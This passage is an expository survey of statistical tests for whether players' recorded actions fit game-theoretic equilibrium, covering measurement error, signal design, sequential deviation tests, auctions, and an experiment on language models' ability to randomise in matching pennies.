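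The concavity condition requires each player's payoff to be concave in that player's own action, but it allows for envy. Deb describes two investment bankers, one of whom owns a Porsche and enjoys it less after the other buys a Lamborghini. If each banker cares about their share of the cars as well as their own consumption, the game can still have a concave potential.

Requiring a potential excludes games of pursuit, in which one player wants to be where the other is and the other wants to be somewhere else. Whenever one of them improves its position, the other has a reason to move, so no single function can rise with every improvement. It is less clear whether the requirement excludes one-sided influence. In the example of the Smiths and the Joneses, Deb points out that if the Smiths enjoy their own purchases enough, their interest in status hardly affects what they do. The Joneses then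 compete with the Smiths, but the Smiths barely respond.

### Other ways to narrow the class of games

An analyst who knows more about the payoffs can replace the concave potential with something better suited. Carvajal and colleagues study Cournot competition, in which firms selling the same good each choose how much to produce. Each firm's payoff is its revenue minus its costs. The analyst sees the market price and the firms' outputs but doesn't know the costs or how demand shifts between rounds.

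This test also needs an added assumption to rule anything out. Without one, every record in which no firm produces exactly the same amount twice fits a Cournot equilibrium. The added assumption is that a firm's marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, never falls as its output grows.

In one example, two firms produce 60 and 110 units when the price is 4, and later 50 and 100 units when the price is 10. At a Cournot equilibrium, each firm's margin (the price minus its marginal cost) is proportional to its output, because all the firms face the same demand curve. In the later round, the larger firm's margin is at most 10, since its marginal cost cannot be negative. The smaller firm produces half as much, so its margin is at most 5 and its marginal cost is at least 5. It produces more in the earlier round, so its marginal cost is at least 5 there too. This is above the price of 4, and no firm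 at equilibrium makes its last unit at a loss. The data therefore fail the test for Cournot equilibrium, and the drop in both outputs may be a sign of collusion.

The Cournot test has a practical advantage over the concave potential because it remains valid when the analyst cannot observe some of the firms. Any subset of the firms in a Cournot market is also playing a Cournot game. In the group test, a missing player can turn a pass into a failure, as happens when B is tested without A. The Cournot test was also powerful enough to reject a real record, that of the oil-producing countries.

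Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2023), in *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*, restrict the direction of influence instead of its shape. They study firms deciding whether to enter a market, and assume that better conditions encourage a firm to enter and a rival's entry discourages it. If both firms enter when conditions are poor, both must also enter when conditions are better. Across many markets, the share that both firms enter therefore cannot fall as conditions improve.

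Their full test lists every pattern of behaviour that is consistent with these assumptions and checks whether some mixture of them reproduces the observed shares. With two firms and three sets of conditions there are 64 patterns, not all of them consistent. In their illustration, seven consistent patterns are enough to match shares that a standard linear model of profits cannot produce. The method allows for several equilibria and does not require concavity, but it needs records from many groups playing the same game, and Ontario's ten zones are only one group. The mix of payoffs must also be the same under all conditions.

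Pursuit games need a different restriction. *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (2013) cites a result that equilibria are exchangeable in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the action pairs (a, b) and (c, d) are both equilibria, then (a, d) and (c, b) must be too. A record that contradicts this cannot be equilibrium play in any zero-sum game, though it may be in some other game.

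### What a pass and a failure establish

If the recorded actions pass the test, at least one game with a concave potential fits them. In the game constructed by the test, every player has the same payoff, so the players could not have done better by choosing together, each within its own budget. A pass therefore does not show whether the players are rivals or teammates, or whether they are separate players or a single owner makes all the decisions. Detecting Pareto-efficient coordination requires a separate test.

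A pass also does not show that the players affect each other, since a group of consistent players who ignore one another passes too. It may not even give information about most of the group, because if one member passes the single-player test without ties, the whole group is bound to pass. An analyst should therefore run the single-player test on each member before interpreting a pass. If the members all fail alone but pass together, as the Ontario zones do, the pass does not depend on one consistent member, but the analyst still has to check how often random players would have passed at the same prices.

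A failure is harder to obtain than a pass and rules out more. It means that no concave potential fits, whatever the weights, which excludes every explanation in which the players ignore each other and each has consistent preferences. The players may still have been at equilibrium in a game without a concave potential, like the two friends on the more expensive network. Their payoffs may also have changed between rounds, or they may not have been playing best responses. Errors in the recorded actions can also produce a failure, because the inequalities make no allowance for them. Two players who each overpaid by a hundredth of a cent in both rounds fail the test, as do two who overpaid by half.

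## Allowing for noise and choosing the external signal

Suppose two players each use 2 units of power in the morning and 2 in the afternoon, on two days with prices of (1, 2) and (2, 1). Each spends 6 a day, and the pair passes the group test, since players who want equal amounts of both would do this. But player 1's meter has a fast clock, which on day 1 counts 0.02 units of morning power as afternoon power. The recorded action, (1.98, 2.02), costs 6.02 at day 1's prices and 5.98 at day 2's, so player 1 appears to have overpaid by 0.02 on each day, when the other day's action would have cost less. Player 2 used the same amounts on both days, so no weight on player 2 can make up for this, and the pair fails the test.

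Some records, such as those of players A and B, have enough slack that they would still pass despite such an error. But *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2018) gives simulation evidence that ignoring errors can lead an analyst to reject consistent consumers too often. The sources of error it lists include misreported spending in surveys, slips of the hand in experiments, and shop scanner prices that omit coupon discounts.

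### The test step by step

Gharehshiran and colleagues adapted the group test to noisy records. Similar tests already existed for single consumers, and *Testing utility maximization with measurement errors in the data* (2009) analyses two ways to derive them. Player i's recorded action in round t, y_t^i, is the true action x_t^i plus an error w_t^i. The hypothesis being tested is that the true actions would pass the original group test.

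The analyst starts by finding the smallest number Φ, zero or above, for which these inequalities have a solution:

V_s ≤ V_t + Σ_i λ_t^i [p_t·(y_s^i − y_t^i) + Φ].

When Φ is zero, this is the ordinary group test. A positive Φ reduces every apparent overpayment by that amount. The inequalities are not linear when both Φ and the weights are unknown, but they are linear for any fixed Φ. Since raising Φ only makes them easier to satisfy, the analyst can try a value, check whether a solver finds a solution, and keep halving the range. In the example where two players each buy (1, 3) and then (3, 1) at the same prices as above, each overpays by 2 in both rounds, so Φ is 2.

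Next, the analyst simulates how large a discrepancy the errors alone could cause. Each simulation draws a full set of errors and computes

M = the largest value, over all pairs of rounds s and t, of Σ_i |p_t·(w_t^i − w_s^i)|.

Suppose the errors in the recorded quantities are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For two players and two rounds, M then exceeds about 1.1 in 5% of simulations.

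Finally, the analyst rejects equilibrium if Φ is above the 5% threshold. Here Φ is 2 and the threshold is 1.1, so errors of this size do not credibly explain the failure.

### Why false rejections are rare

If the true actions fit equilibrium, some values of V and some weights solve the original inequalities. Using the recorded actions instead can make an inequality fall short, but by no more than Σ_i λ_t^i p_t·(w_t^i − w_s^i). Each player's discrepancy in this sum is at most M, so the shortfall is at most M times the sum of the weights. Setting Φ equal to M adds back that amount, so the smallest Φ that works is never larger than M when the hypothesis is true. It can therefore exceed the threshold only in the 5% of cases in which M does.

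The actual rate of Type I errors is usually below 5%, because M is based on the assumptions that the noise pushes in the worst direction and that the true record has no slack. These cautious assumptions make Type II errors more likely.

Krishnamurthy gives a version of the theorem for one player and also asserts the converse, that the true choices were consistent whenever Φ is no larger than M. The converse fails in a small example. Suppose a player's true choices at the same two price pairs are (1.98, 2.02) and (2, 2), which fail GARP. If the player's meter adds 0.1 to the first quantity on day 1, the recorded choices pass, so Φ is zero, which is below M. Failing to reject equilibrium therefore does not prove equilibrium, even when the analyst knows everything about the noise.

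### What the analyst has to know about the errors

The simulation requires the joint distribution of the errors as an input. M grows in proportion to the size of the errors, so an analyst who assumes errors twice as large as the real ones doubles the threshold and may miss real inconsistencies. If the analyst instead assumes errors half as large, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. In Krishnamurthy's version, the errors may be correlated with each other but must not depend on the true actions, as they would if a meter misread by 1% of whatever passed through it.

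Aguiar and Kashaev's test for consumers needs much less information. It requires only a condition on the average error, for example that people report their total spending correctly on average, even if they misreport individual items. Because this is an average across consumers, the test needs records of many people and would not help with a single group of ten zones.

Aguiar and Kashaev also show that a test's result can depend heavily on where the errors are. In a well-known experiment, the ordinary test rejects consistent choice for most subjects. They could no longer reject it when they allowed for subjects misperceiving the prices, but they strongly rejected it when they allowed only for slips in the amounts chosen. The noisy group test allows for errors only in the actions, so an analyst who also doubts that the players saw the right prices needs a different threshold. Krishnamurthy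 notes that a similar method works for a single player that sees the signal with noise.

### Leniency in large groups

The formula for M adds a term for every player, so the threshold rises with the size of the group. The relaxation Φ does not rise to match, and can even fall, because each inequality compares it with a weighted average of the players' overpayments. If one player would pass alone with a relaxation of 0.5, the group needs at most 0.5, because the analyst can give the other players very small weights.

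Suppose every member of a group buys (1, 3) and then (3, 1), and the errors are as before. Then Φ is 2 whatever the size of the group.

| Players | Φ | 5% threshold, adding the players' terms | 5% threshold, using only the largest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

The test rejects equilibrium when there are one or two such players but not when there are five or ten, although each could have saved 2 of the 7 it spent.

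Much of this leniency is avoidable. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the proof still works if M is the largest discrepancy of any one player instead of the sum over all players. The absolute value signs are also unnecessary, because an error matters only when it makes a player seem to overpay. Krishnamurthy's formula for one player already omits them. With both changes, the threshold for ten players drops from 3.7 to 0.9, and the test rejects equilibrium for every group in the table while keeping its 5% guarantee. But a single consistent member can still make the whole group pass.

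A longer record also raises the threshold, because M is a maximum over all pairs of rounds. The 79-day Ontario record, for example, contains 6,162 ordered pairs. But more rounds give inconsistent players more chances to contradict themselves, which can raise Φ too.

### How much noise would be needed to pass

Analysts who do not know how accurate their data are, as is often the case, can instead calculate how large the errors would have to be for the record to pass. This takes one division, because M is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. The single player in the table needs a relaxation of 2, and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a threshold of about 0.68, so the standard deviation would have to be about 0.29 for that player's record to pass.

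Hal Varian used this kind of reasoning in 1985 to judge whether firms were minimising their costs, as Tsionas and Zelenyuk (2022) recount in *Testing for Optimization Behavior in Production when Data is with Measurement Errors*. He looked for the smallest change to the firms' recorded inputs that would remove every violation, and found that the violations were statistically significant only if the standard error of the data was below 0.05%. Varian doubted anyone believed the data were that accurate, so he did not count the violations as evidence against cost minimisation.

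The answer is most useful when the required error is much larger or smaller than the meter's known error. If a meter is accurate to 1% and errors of 30% would be needed to explain the record, metering errors do not explain the failure. If errors of only 0.05% would be needed, metering errors could easily explain it. This does not show that they did, because a player with slightly inconsistent preferences would leave the same record.

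The calculation is not a test and has no Type I error rate, because the analyst picks the noise level after seeing the data, and every record passes at some level, even one from players who choose at random. Aguiar and Kashaev raise a similar objection to methods that look for the smallest change needed for a record to pass. The efficiency indices for single players do not solve this problem either. Dembo argues that measuring the distance to a consistent record has no statistical foundation, and shows that Afriat's, Varian's and the Houtman-Maks indices all lack basic statistical properties.

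The noise needed also depends on the size of the group. With the summed version of M, ten copies of the player who needed 0.29 would need only about 0.05, although each copy is no more consistent than the original. Gharehshiran and colleagues avoided this problem when they calculated the noise needed for individual Ontario zones, since each zone was a group of one. They still had to decide how much noise was too much. One way to set that limit is to calculate how much noise random choices would need at the same prices and check whether the real players need clearly less.

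If the meters are almost perfect, however, the test may reject players for trivial overpayments. *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (Varian, 1990) distinguishes statistically significant violations from those large enough to matter economically. An analyst should therefore report Φ, which is in units of money, along with the test result.

### Choosing signals that expose inconsistency

An analyst who controls the signal can expose inconsistency only by making the budget lines cross. In a two-round record, they must cross for every player, because the whole group passes the test if even one player's lines do not cross. Keeping the players' incomes steady while changing the relative prices therefore helps.

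It is less obvious how far to change the prices. Suppose they are (1, k) in round 1 and (k, 1) in round 2, and a single player with the same income in both rounds picks a random point on each budget line. The player fails the test with probability 1/(1 + k)², and can overpay in a round by at most 1 − 1/k of what it spends.

| k | Chance that a random player fails | Largest possible overpayment |
|---|---|---|
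| 1.1 | 23% | 9% |
| 2 | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 90% |

If the record has no errors, nearly equal prices are best for detecting random choice. But they produce only small overpayments, which the allowance for noise can hide. Very unequal prices can produce large overpayments but seldom do. The best prices to use depend on the noise, the number of players and the kind of behaviour the analyst hopes to detect.

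Offering fewer goods usually helps too. Crawford and Tian find that better experimental design can slow the loss of power as goods are added, but cannot prevent it.

There is usually no formula for the best signals, so Gharehshiran and colleagues search for them by simulation. With two goods and 20 rounds there are 40 prices to choose. Their method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), changes all 40 at once:

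1. Start with any positive prices.
2. Toss a coin for each price to decide whether to nudge it up or down.
3. Simulate many records of non-equilibrium play at the nudged prices, and count the share that the test fails to reject. Do the same with every nudge reversed.
4. Move each price in the direction of its nudge in whichever version had the lower share, by an amount proportional to the difference between the two shares.
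5. Repeat from the new prices.

Suppose the nudges are 0.1 and the test misses 40% of the simulated records in the first version and 34% in the second. The estimated slope is 0.06 divided by 0.2, or 0.3. With a step size of 0.2, each price moves by 0.06 in the direction of its second nudge.

Changing one price at a time would take 80 evaluations per step instead of two. Using only two is less accurate, because the estimated slope for one price also reflects the changes to the other 39. Those effects have random signs, so they tend to cancel out over many steps. The evaluations are also noisy. With 100 simulated records in each, chance alone could easily produce a gap of six percentage points, so some steps will go the wrong way. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the search settles at a point where small changes no longer help, although a very different set of prices might do better.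 Repeating the search from other starting prices is an easy way to check.

M depends on the prices, so the analyst has to simulate a new threshold for each set of prices tried in the search. The analyst should also finish the search before collecting the record to be tested. If the prices depend on errors in that record, the simulated errors no longer have the right distribution and the 5% guarantee may fail.

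The search also needs a model of non-equilibrium play. In their simulation with malicious accounts, Gharehshiran and colleagues modelled this play as random choice, so the prices they found may be less effective at exposing other non-equilibrium behaviour.

*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* avoids choosing a model of this kind. It assumes that a single player's choices change smoothly with prices and that the analyst draws the prices at random. With enough draws, any rule that fits the observed choices must be close to the player's real rule almost everywhere. If the real rule is far from consistent, the record will eventually fail the consistency test, whatever form the inconsistency takes. The theory gives a number of rounds sufficient to detect a departure of a given size, but to use it the analyst must know how sharply the player's choices can change with prices,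 which is often hard to find out. The result also assumes exact records and a player who acts alone, so it does not give a sample size for a noisy group.

Whichever way the analyst chooses the signals, a player who knows about the test may adapt its behaviour to it.

### When the players move the signal

An analyst who observes the signal but does not choose it has a further problem if the signal depends on the players' actions, as market prices usually do. The tests assume that a player could have bought any other combination of goods at the recorded prices. A large buyer could not, because buying a different combination would have changed the prices.

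Suppose player B needs one unit of either good in each round and doesn't care which. Each good costs 1 if B doesn't buy it, but B is so large that buying a unit raises that good's price to 2. In round 1, B happens to buy good 2, and the analyst records prices of (1, 2). In round 2, B buys good 1, and the analyst records (2, 1). This is the same record that failed GARP earlier with an efficiency index of 0.5. Yet B wasted nothing, because the other good was priced at 1 only because B didn't buy it, and either good would have cost B 2 in either round.

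Prices can also mislead when every player is small. A cold afternoon changes players' payoffs so that everyone wants more power, and their combined demand raises the price. The record then shows people buying more power just when it becomes more expensive, which can look inconsistent even though each of them responded sensibly to the cold.

Both problems may affect Ontario, where the wholesale price depends partly on consumption and some of the ten zones are very large. Allowing for noise solves neither, because the threshold covers random errors in the recorded actions, not the analyst's assumptions about what the alternatives would have cost. Those assumptions can be wrong even when the prices and actions are accurate.

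In 1985 Varian defended treating prices as exact and fixed because standard regressions did the same. Tsionas and Zelenyuk reply that economists now examine this assumption much more closely. They model prices and quantities together, allow both to contain errors, and let the two be correlated. This requires assumptions about the distributions and about which values are plausible before seeing the data. When they applied the method to large American banks in 2009, they found little support for cost minimisation under any of the prior assumptions they tried. Support for profit maximisation ranged from weak to strong, depending on those assumptions.

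An analyst who knows how the market works can build the price's response into the payoffs instead. In the Cournot test, for example, each firm takes into account that producing more will lower the price. In other markets, the analyst can look for price changes with an outside cause, such as a breakdown at a distant power station. These separate the effect of the price from the effect of the weather, but the price would still have been different if a large buyer had acted differently. A tariff that the supplier sets in advance and assigns to days at random removes both problems because nothing the players do or want that day can affect it.

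## Testing play against a known equilibrium

An analyst who knows the payoffs or the equilibrium strategies can compare what each player did with what equilibrium prescribes, instead of searching for a function that fits the observed actions. The analyst can test each player separately, so one player whose actions are consistent with equilibrium cannot make a whole group pass.

### What a mixed equilibrium predicts

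In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins the round if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin, because an opponent could exploit any other pattern. At equilibrium, each player should choose heads about half the time, independently of what happened in earlier rounds.

A player who strictly alternates between heads and tails gets the frequencies right, but an opponent who notices will win every round. This pattern can be detected by counting how often the player switches. A fair coin changes face in half of all consecutive pairs of tosses, so a player who switches 60% of the time is predictable even if they play heads and tails equally often.

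In professional sport, analysts usually can't calculate the equilibrium mix because no one knows the exact payoffs, such as the chance of scoring a penalty for each combination of kick and dive. But a player who uses two actions in equilibrium must do equally well with both, or they would use the better one more. A penalty taker should therefore score on the same share of kicks to the left as to the right, and a tennis player should win the same share of points on serves to either side.

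*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) summarises evidence that, in laboratory games with mixed equilibria, the frequencies across all subjects often approach equilibrium while individual subjects depart from it. Professionals who play such games repeatedly and for high stakes come closer to the equilibrium mix. Foster cites Walker and Wooders (2001) on tennis, and Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) and Palacios-Huerta (2003) on penalty kicks.

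Penalties are scarce, which limits what a test of one kicker can show. If a kicker scores 85% of the time to one side and 75% to the other, a test at the 5% level needs about 250 kicks to each side to detect the difference with 80% power, and no footballer takes 500 penalties in a career.

Pooling kickers gives a larger sample but can create a false difference in scoring rates between the two sides. Suppose two kickers take 100 penalties each. One scores 90% of the time to either side and kicks left 70 times. The other scores 70% of the time to either side and kicks left 30 times. Together they score 84% of the time to the left and 76% to the right.

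### A lone deviator loses nothing

When the goalkeeper dives each way with the equilibrium frequencies, the kicker's success rate is the same on both sides. It stays the same even if the kicker favours the left too much, until the goalkeeper adjusts. In any mixed equilibrium, a player can shift among the actions it is supposed to mix without losing anything on average, as long as everyone else keeps to the equilibrium. An observer therefore cannot detect the deviation from the player's earnings.

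A version of matching pennies that Goeree and Holt studied in 2001, and that Foster reused, makes this clearer. Each cell lists Row's prize first, then Column's.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Row has to make Column indifferent, and Column's prizes do not depend on k, so Row should play Top half the time for any k. Column has to make Row indifferent, so Column should play Left with probability 1/k. Raising Row's prize for Top therefore changes Column's equilibrium strategy but not Row's.

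When k is 8 and Column plays its equilibrium strategy, Row earns 1.875 on average from either action, so it could play Top every time without earning less. Column could then earn 2 by always playing Right, rather than the 1.5 it earns at equilibrium. An analyst who looked for players with a better action available would flag Column and not Row, even though Row is the one departing from equilibrium.

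To catch Row, the analyst has to compare its choices with the equilibrium probabilities. The number of rounds this takes depends on the size of the deviation. For a fair coin, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs roughly the following:

| True share of heads | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 20,000 |

Halving the deviation roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed to detect it. Testing many players also requires a stricter threshold for each. If an analyst separately tests 20 players who are following the equilibrium, each at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one is 64%.

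### Tests that allow checking at any time

These figures apply when the analyst fixes the number of rounds in advance. If the analyst instead repeats the test after every 100 rounds and stops at the first rejection, a player who is following the equilibrium can be wrongly rejected at any of ten tests over 1,000 rounds. This raises the Type I error rate from 5% to about 19%.

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets against equilibrium. To look for a player who chooses heads 55% of the time, the analyst starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, for each head and by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, for each tail. These factors are likelihood ratios, the probability of the choice under the suspected deviation divided by its probability under equilibrium.

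If the player is tossing a fair coin, the average factor is 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check the score after every round and still keep the Type I error rate at or below 5%.

If the player chooses heads 55% of the time, the logarithm of the score rises by about 0.005 per round on average. It has to climb from 0 to about 3, the logarithm of 20, which takes about 600 rounds on average. A formula from Gauthier and colleagues gives an upper limit of 619 rounds for this average.

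The comparison with 780 rounds makes the sequential test look better than it is, because the fixed-length test checks for a preference in either direction and the sequential test checks only one. A fixed-length test for excess heads alone would need about 620 rounds. The sequential test can cover both directions by averaging two scores, one for each direction, but this raises the average wait to about 740 rounds. The wait also varies a lot. Even when the analyst bets in the right direction, about a quarter of players who choose heads 55% of the time are still undetected after 780 rounds. The sequential test's main advantage is that it ends earlier when deviations are larger. The same bets would detect a player who chose heads 70% of the time after about 85 rounds.

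### Payoffs known, strategies unknown

Gauthier and colleagues' main test is for an analyst who knows the payoffs but not which equilibrium the players are supposed to follow. An earlier fixed-sample test by Babichenko and colleagues required the analyst to know both. For every player and every action, the new test keeps a score that grows whenever that action would have earned the player more than the action actually chosen. Each round, the score is multiplied by 1 + λg, where g is the extra payoff the action would have brought, on a scale from −1 to 1, and λ sets how strongly g affects the score. At equilibrium no alternative pays more on average, so no score should keep growing.

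The threshold is the number of player-action pairs divided by the permitted error rate. For two players with two actions each and a 5% error rate, the threshold is 80. The guarantee assumes that the players draw their actions from the same probabilities in every round, independently of earlier rounds. The analyst must also know what each unused action would have earned, given what the other players did.

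In simulations of a two-player, two-action game, the test with small bets raised a false alarm in only 3 of 300 equilibrium runs of 4,000 rounds each, well below the allowed error rate of 20%. When one player could have gained 5% of the payoff range by switching, the test took about 910 rounds on average to detect it at an allowed error rate of 5%.

A larger simulation demonstrates the problem of the lone deviator. Twenty players each played rock-paper-scissors against all the others. Fifteen followed the equilibrium and chose each action a third of the time, while five chose rock 60% of the time. Most of the alarms were for the fifteen equilibrium players, because they could have gained by switching to paper when rock was so common.

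Gauthier and colleagues consider this correct, because the test is meant to detect players who could have earned more by playing differently, not those who caused the departure from equilibrium. The payoffs support their view. Every player earned 0.5 on average, but by always playing paper, a player who followed the equilibrium would have gained about 0.053 and a biased player about 0.042. The scores of players who followed the equilibrium therefore tended to grow faster.

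The payoff test was also slow, taking 2,025 rounds on average. A version that limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, instead of the chance of any false alarm, took 1,248. Testing only the ten most promising player-action pairs, chosen using the first 50 rounds, cut this to 802.

Likelihood ratios would do much better here if the analyst knew the equilibrium and guessed the form of the bias. To detect a player who chooses rock 60% of the time, the analyst would multiply that player's score by 1.8 after each rock and by 0.6 after any other choice. With 20 players and the same 20% error rate, the threshold is 100, and a biased player's score would reach it within about 35 rounds on average. The alarms would also indicate which five players had deviated.

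The likelihood method extends to games in which the right action depends on the situation. In such games, checking whether a player could have gained by acting differently would require working out how the whole game would have gone, so Gauthier and colleagues test only whether the player follows a given strategy. They computed an equilibrium for a simple football game on a small grid and mixed in a timid strategy that advanced on goal far less often. Before testing, they had to give every action at least a small probability, because otherwise a single use of an action that the equilibrium rules out would have ended the test. Halving the weight on the timid strategy roughly quadrupled the detection time, much as with the coin.

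### Players who test each other

In a repeated game, the players themselves can use these tests to enforce an agreement. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree to choose their actions with certain probabilities, although each might gain in the short run by doing something else. Everyone sees the actions but not the probabilities, so the players test whether the actions fit the agreement. After the first rejection, they all switch permanently to an equilibrium of the single-round game that gives them no higher a payoff than the agreement did. If they care enough about the future, this threat keeps them close to the agreement.

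The first version of the strategy multiplies likelihood ratios, using estimates of each player's probabilities that are updated from past choices after adding one to each count. If a player has chosen heads seven times in ten, the estimated probability of heads is 8/12, so another head multiplies the score by 1.33 and a tail by 0.67. For a player who chooses heads 55% of the time, having to estimate this probability raises the average wait from about 600 rounds to about 1,100.

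With N players, the group starts punishing when any score reaches N/γ, which keeps the chance of ever punishing an innocent group at or below γ. Capitaine and colleagues also prove that a player who deviates noticeably gets caught in finite time on average, but only if the player uses the same probabilities in every round.

The test is slower to detect a deviation if the player follows the equilibrium at first. With the bets of 1.1 and 0.9, 1,000 rounds of equilibrium play typically shrink the score to about 0.007. If the player then started choosing heads 55% of the time, the score would take about 1,600 more rounds to reach 20, instead of the 600 it would take if the player had deviated from the start. Gauthier and colleagues likewise assume that any deviation is present from the first round.

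Capitaine and colleagues' second version divides the game into batches and tests each one separately, so good behaviour in earlier batches can't offset a later deviation. This limits what a player can gain from any deviation, however elaborate. The resulting strategies are also an approximate equilibrium from almost any point in the game onwards, not only from the start.

The drawback is false alarms. With two players, two actions, batches of 500 rounds and a tolerance of ten percentage points, their formula limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.04% per batch. But in an endless game, one will eventually occur and trigger punishment.

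Both versions compare frequencies, so neither would catch a player who was supposed to toss a fair coin but alternated between heads and tails.

### Knowing only the shape of the equilibrium

In a sealed-bid auction, bidders know what the item is worth to them, but the analyst sees only their bids and so cannot say what any one bidder should have bid. Theory still predicts that bidders who value the item more will bid more. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test this prediction from the bids alone.

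Consider an auction with two bidders in which the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Let G(b) be the chance that the rival bids less than b, and let g(b) be the rate at which this chance rises with b. Raising a bid slightly costs G(b) per unit, because the bidder pays more whenever it would have won anyway. It also brings extra wins at a rate of g(b), each worth v − b to a bidder who values the item at v. At the best bid the two balance, so

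v = b + G(b)/g(b).

With N bidders, the last term is divided by N − 1. The analyst can estimate every term on the right side of the equation from the bids. If the bidders are at equilibrium, the value calculated this way must rise with the bid. Hsu and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness conditions, a record of bids fits a monotone equilibrium exactly when the bids are independent, they come from the same distribution, and the calculated value rises with the bid.

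A record fails if its bids range from 0 to 1, with 20% spread evenly over the lower half and 80% spread evenly over the upper half. Just below 0.5, g is 0.4, so the formula gives a value of 0.5 + 0.2/0.4 = 1. Just above 0.5, g is 1.6 and the value is only 0.625. Someone who valued the item at 1 would not bid just below 0.5, because a slightly higher bid would beat many more rivals.

Estimating g directly is difficult in small samples, so Hsu and colleagues replace the condition with many inequalities between averages over different ranges of bids. They sum the squared violations and resample the auctions to estimate how large a sum chance alone would produce. As the number of auctions grows, the Type I error rate stays within the chosen limit, and the probability of detecting any fixed violation approaches one. The same approach works for contests, contributions to a public good and Cournot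 competition between firms with private information.

Bidders can pass the test without playing the equilibrium. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that each bids half their value in equilibrium. Bidders who always bid 80% of their value would still pass, because their bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 and the formula assigns them values between 0 and 1.6. An analyst would need to know the true values to tell that they were bidding too much.

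A failure can also have several causes. The bidders may have made mistakes, misjudged their rivals or colluded, or they may have had different distributions of values, or values that depended on each other. Hsu and colleagues applied the test to contracts for asphalt paving. They found evidence against monotone bidding where an earlier study had detected collusion, and did not reject monotone bidding where that study had found none. For this reason, such tests also interest investigators of bidding rings.

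### Language models in matching pennies

Foster gave the asymmetric game to three open-weight language models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The models made each decision in a new conversation, against an opponent described only as another participant. Foster varied the letters that stood for the actions, the order in which the prompt listed them, the size of the prizes and k. For each role and value of k, each open-weight model made 1,440 decisions and each commercial model made 360.

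When the models reasoned before answering, all six responded to Row's own prize, which should not affect Row's play in equilibrium. At k = 8 they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of decisions, close to the 96% for Goeree and Holt's human subjects. At k = 4 and k = 8, the tests rejected equilibrium for every model in both roles.

Ignorance of the theory does not always explain this. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster sampled and read, the model calculated the equilibrium mix but then argued for a single action.

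At k = 2, the overall frequencies were close to the equilibrium of one half, but the models were not mixing. As Row, Gemma 4 chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 decisions. Its play was evenly split overall only because Foster had listed each action first equally often. A test of the pooled frequencies would not have detected that Gemma 4 never randomised.

In a separate task, Foster told the models to pick one of two letters with given probabilities and showed them their earlier picks. When the probabilities were equal, Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. A fair coin would do that in about 12 of the 48. Five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices.

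Foster also offered the models a random-number generator. The table compares two models' choices at k = 4 and k = 8 with equilibrium.

| Choice | Equilibrium | Haiku alone | Haiku with generator | Gemma 4 alone | Gemma 4 with generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top as Row, k = 4 | 50% | 98.6% | 49.7% | 99.8% | 96.3% |
| Top as Row, k = 8 | 50% | 95.0% | 55.0% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Left as Column, k = 4 | 25% | 19.4% | 28.3% | 16.2% | 9.9% |
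| Left as Column, k = 8 | 12.5% | 16.7% | 10.6% | 14.7% | 9.0% |

Haiku used the generator in nearly every decision. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% at the higher values of k, so its choices barely moved towards equilibrium. When the models played without the generator, an opponent who studied a model's past choices could have earned between 16% and 56% more than at equilibrium, depending on the model.

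With the generator, the tests did not reject equilibrium for Haiku in any of the four cases. Foster warns that this does not show that Haiku was at equilibrium. If Haiku's true share of Top were 55%, a test on 360 decisions would miss the deviation more than half the time. Foster's estimates also do not rule out that an opponent who fully knew Haiku's probabilities could earn up to 14% more than at equilibrium.

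The results may not carry over to other descriptions of the same game. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, fitted simple rules that predicted several older models' choices in seven economic tasks from the payoffs alone. Rules fitted under some wordings often predicted choices under another wording worse than rules fitted to that wording, although the payoffs were the same. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did better. In Foster's experiment, changing the size of the prizes alone shifted some choices. With reasoning but no generator, Luna played Left as Column at k = 8 in 17.5% of decisions when the base prize was $10, 32.5% at $100 and 19.2% at $1,000. The equilibrium is 12.5% in every case.

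## Several equilibria and payoffs that fit everything

Suppose two users of a social network each decide every evening whether to post, and an analyst knows nothing about their payoffs. If both users' payoffs are constant, any record of their posting fits equilibrium, just as a constant payoff is consistent with anything a single player does. Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett (2016) point out in *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* that an analyst who sees only actions cannot exclude this constant game, however long the record.

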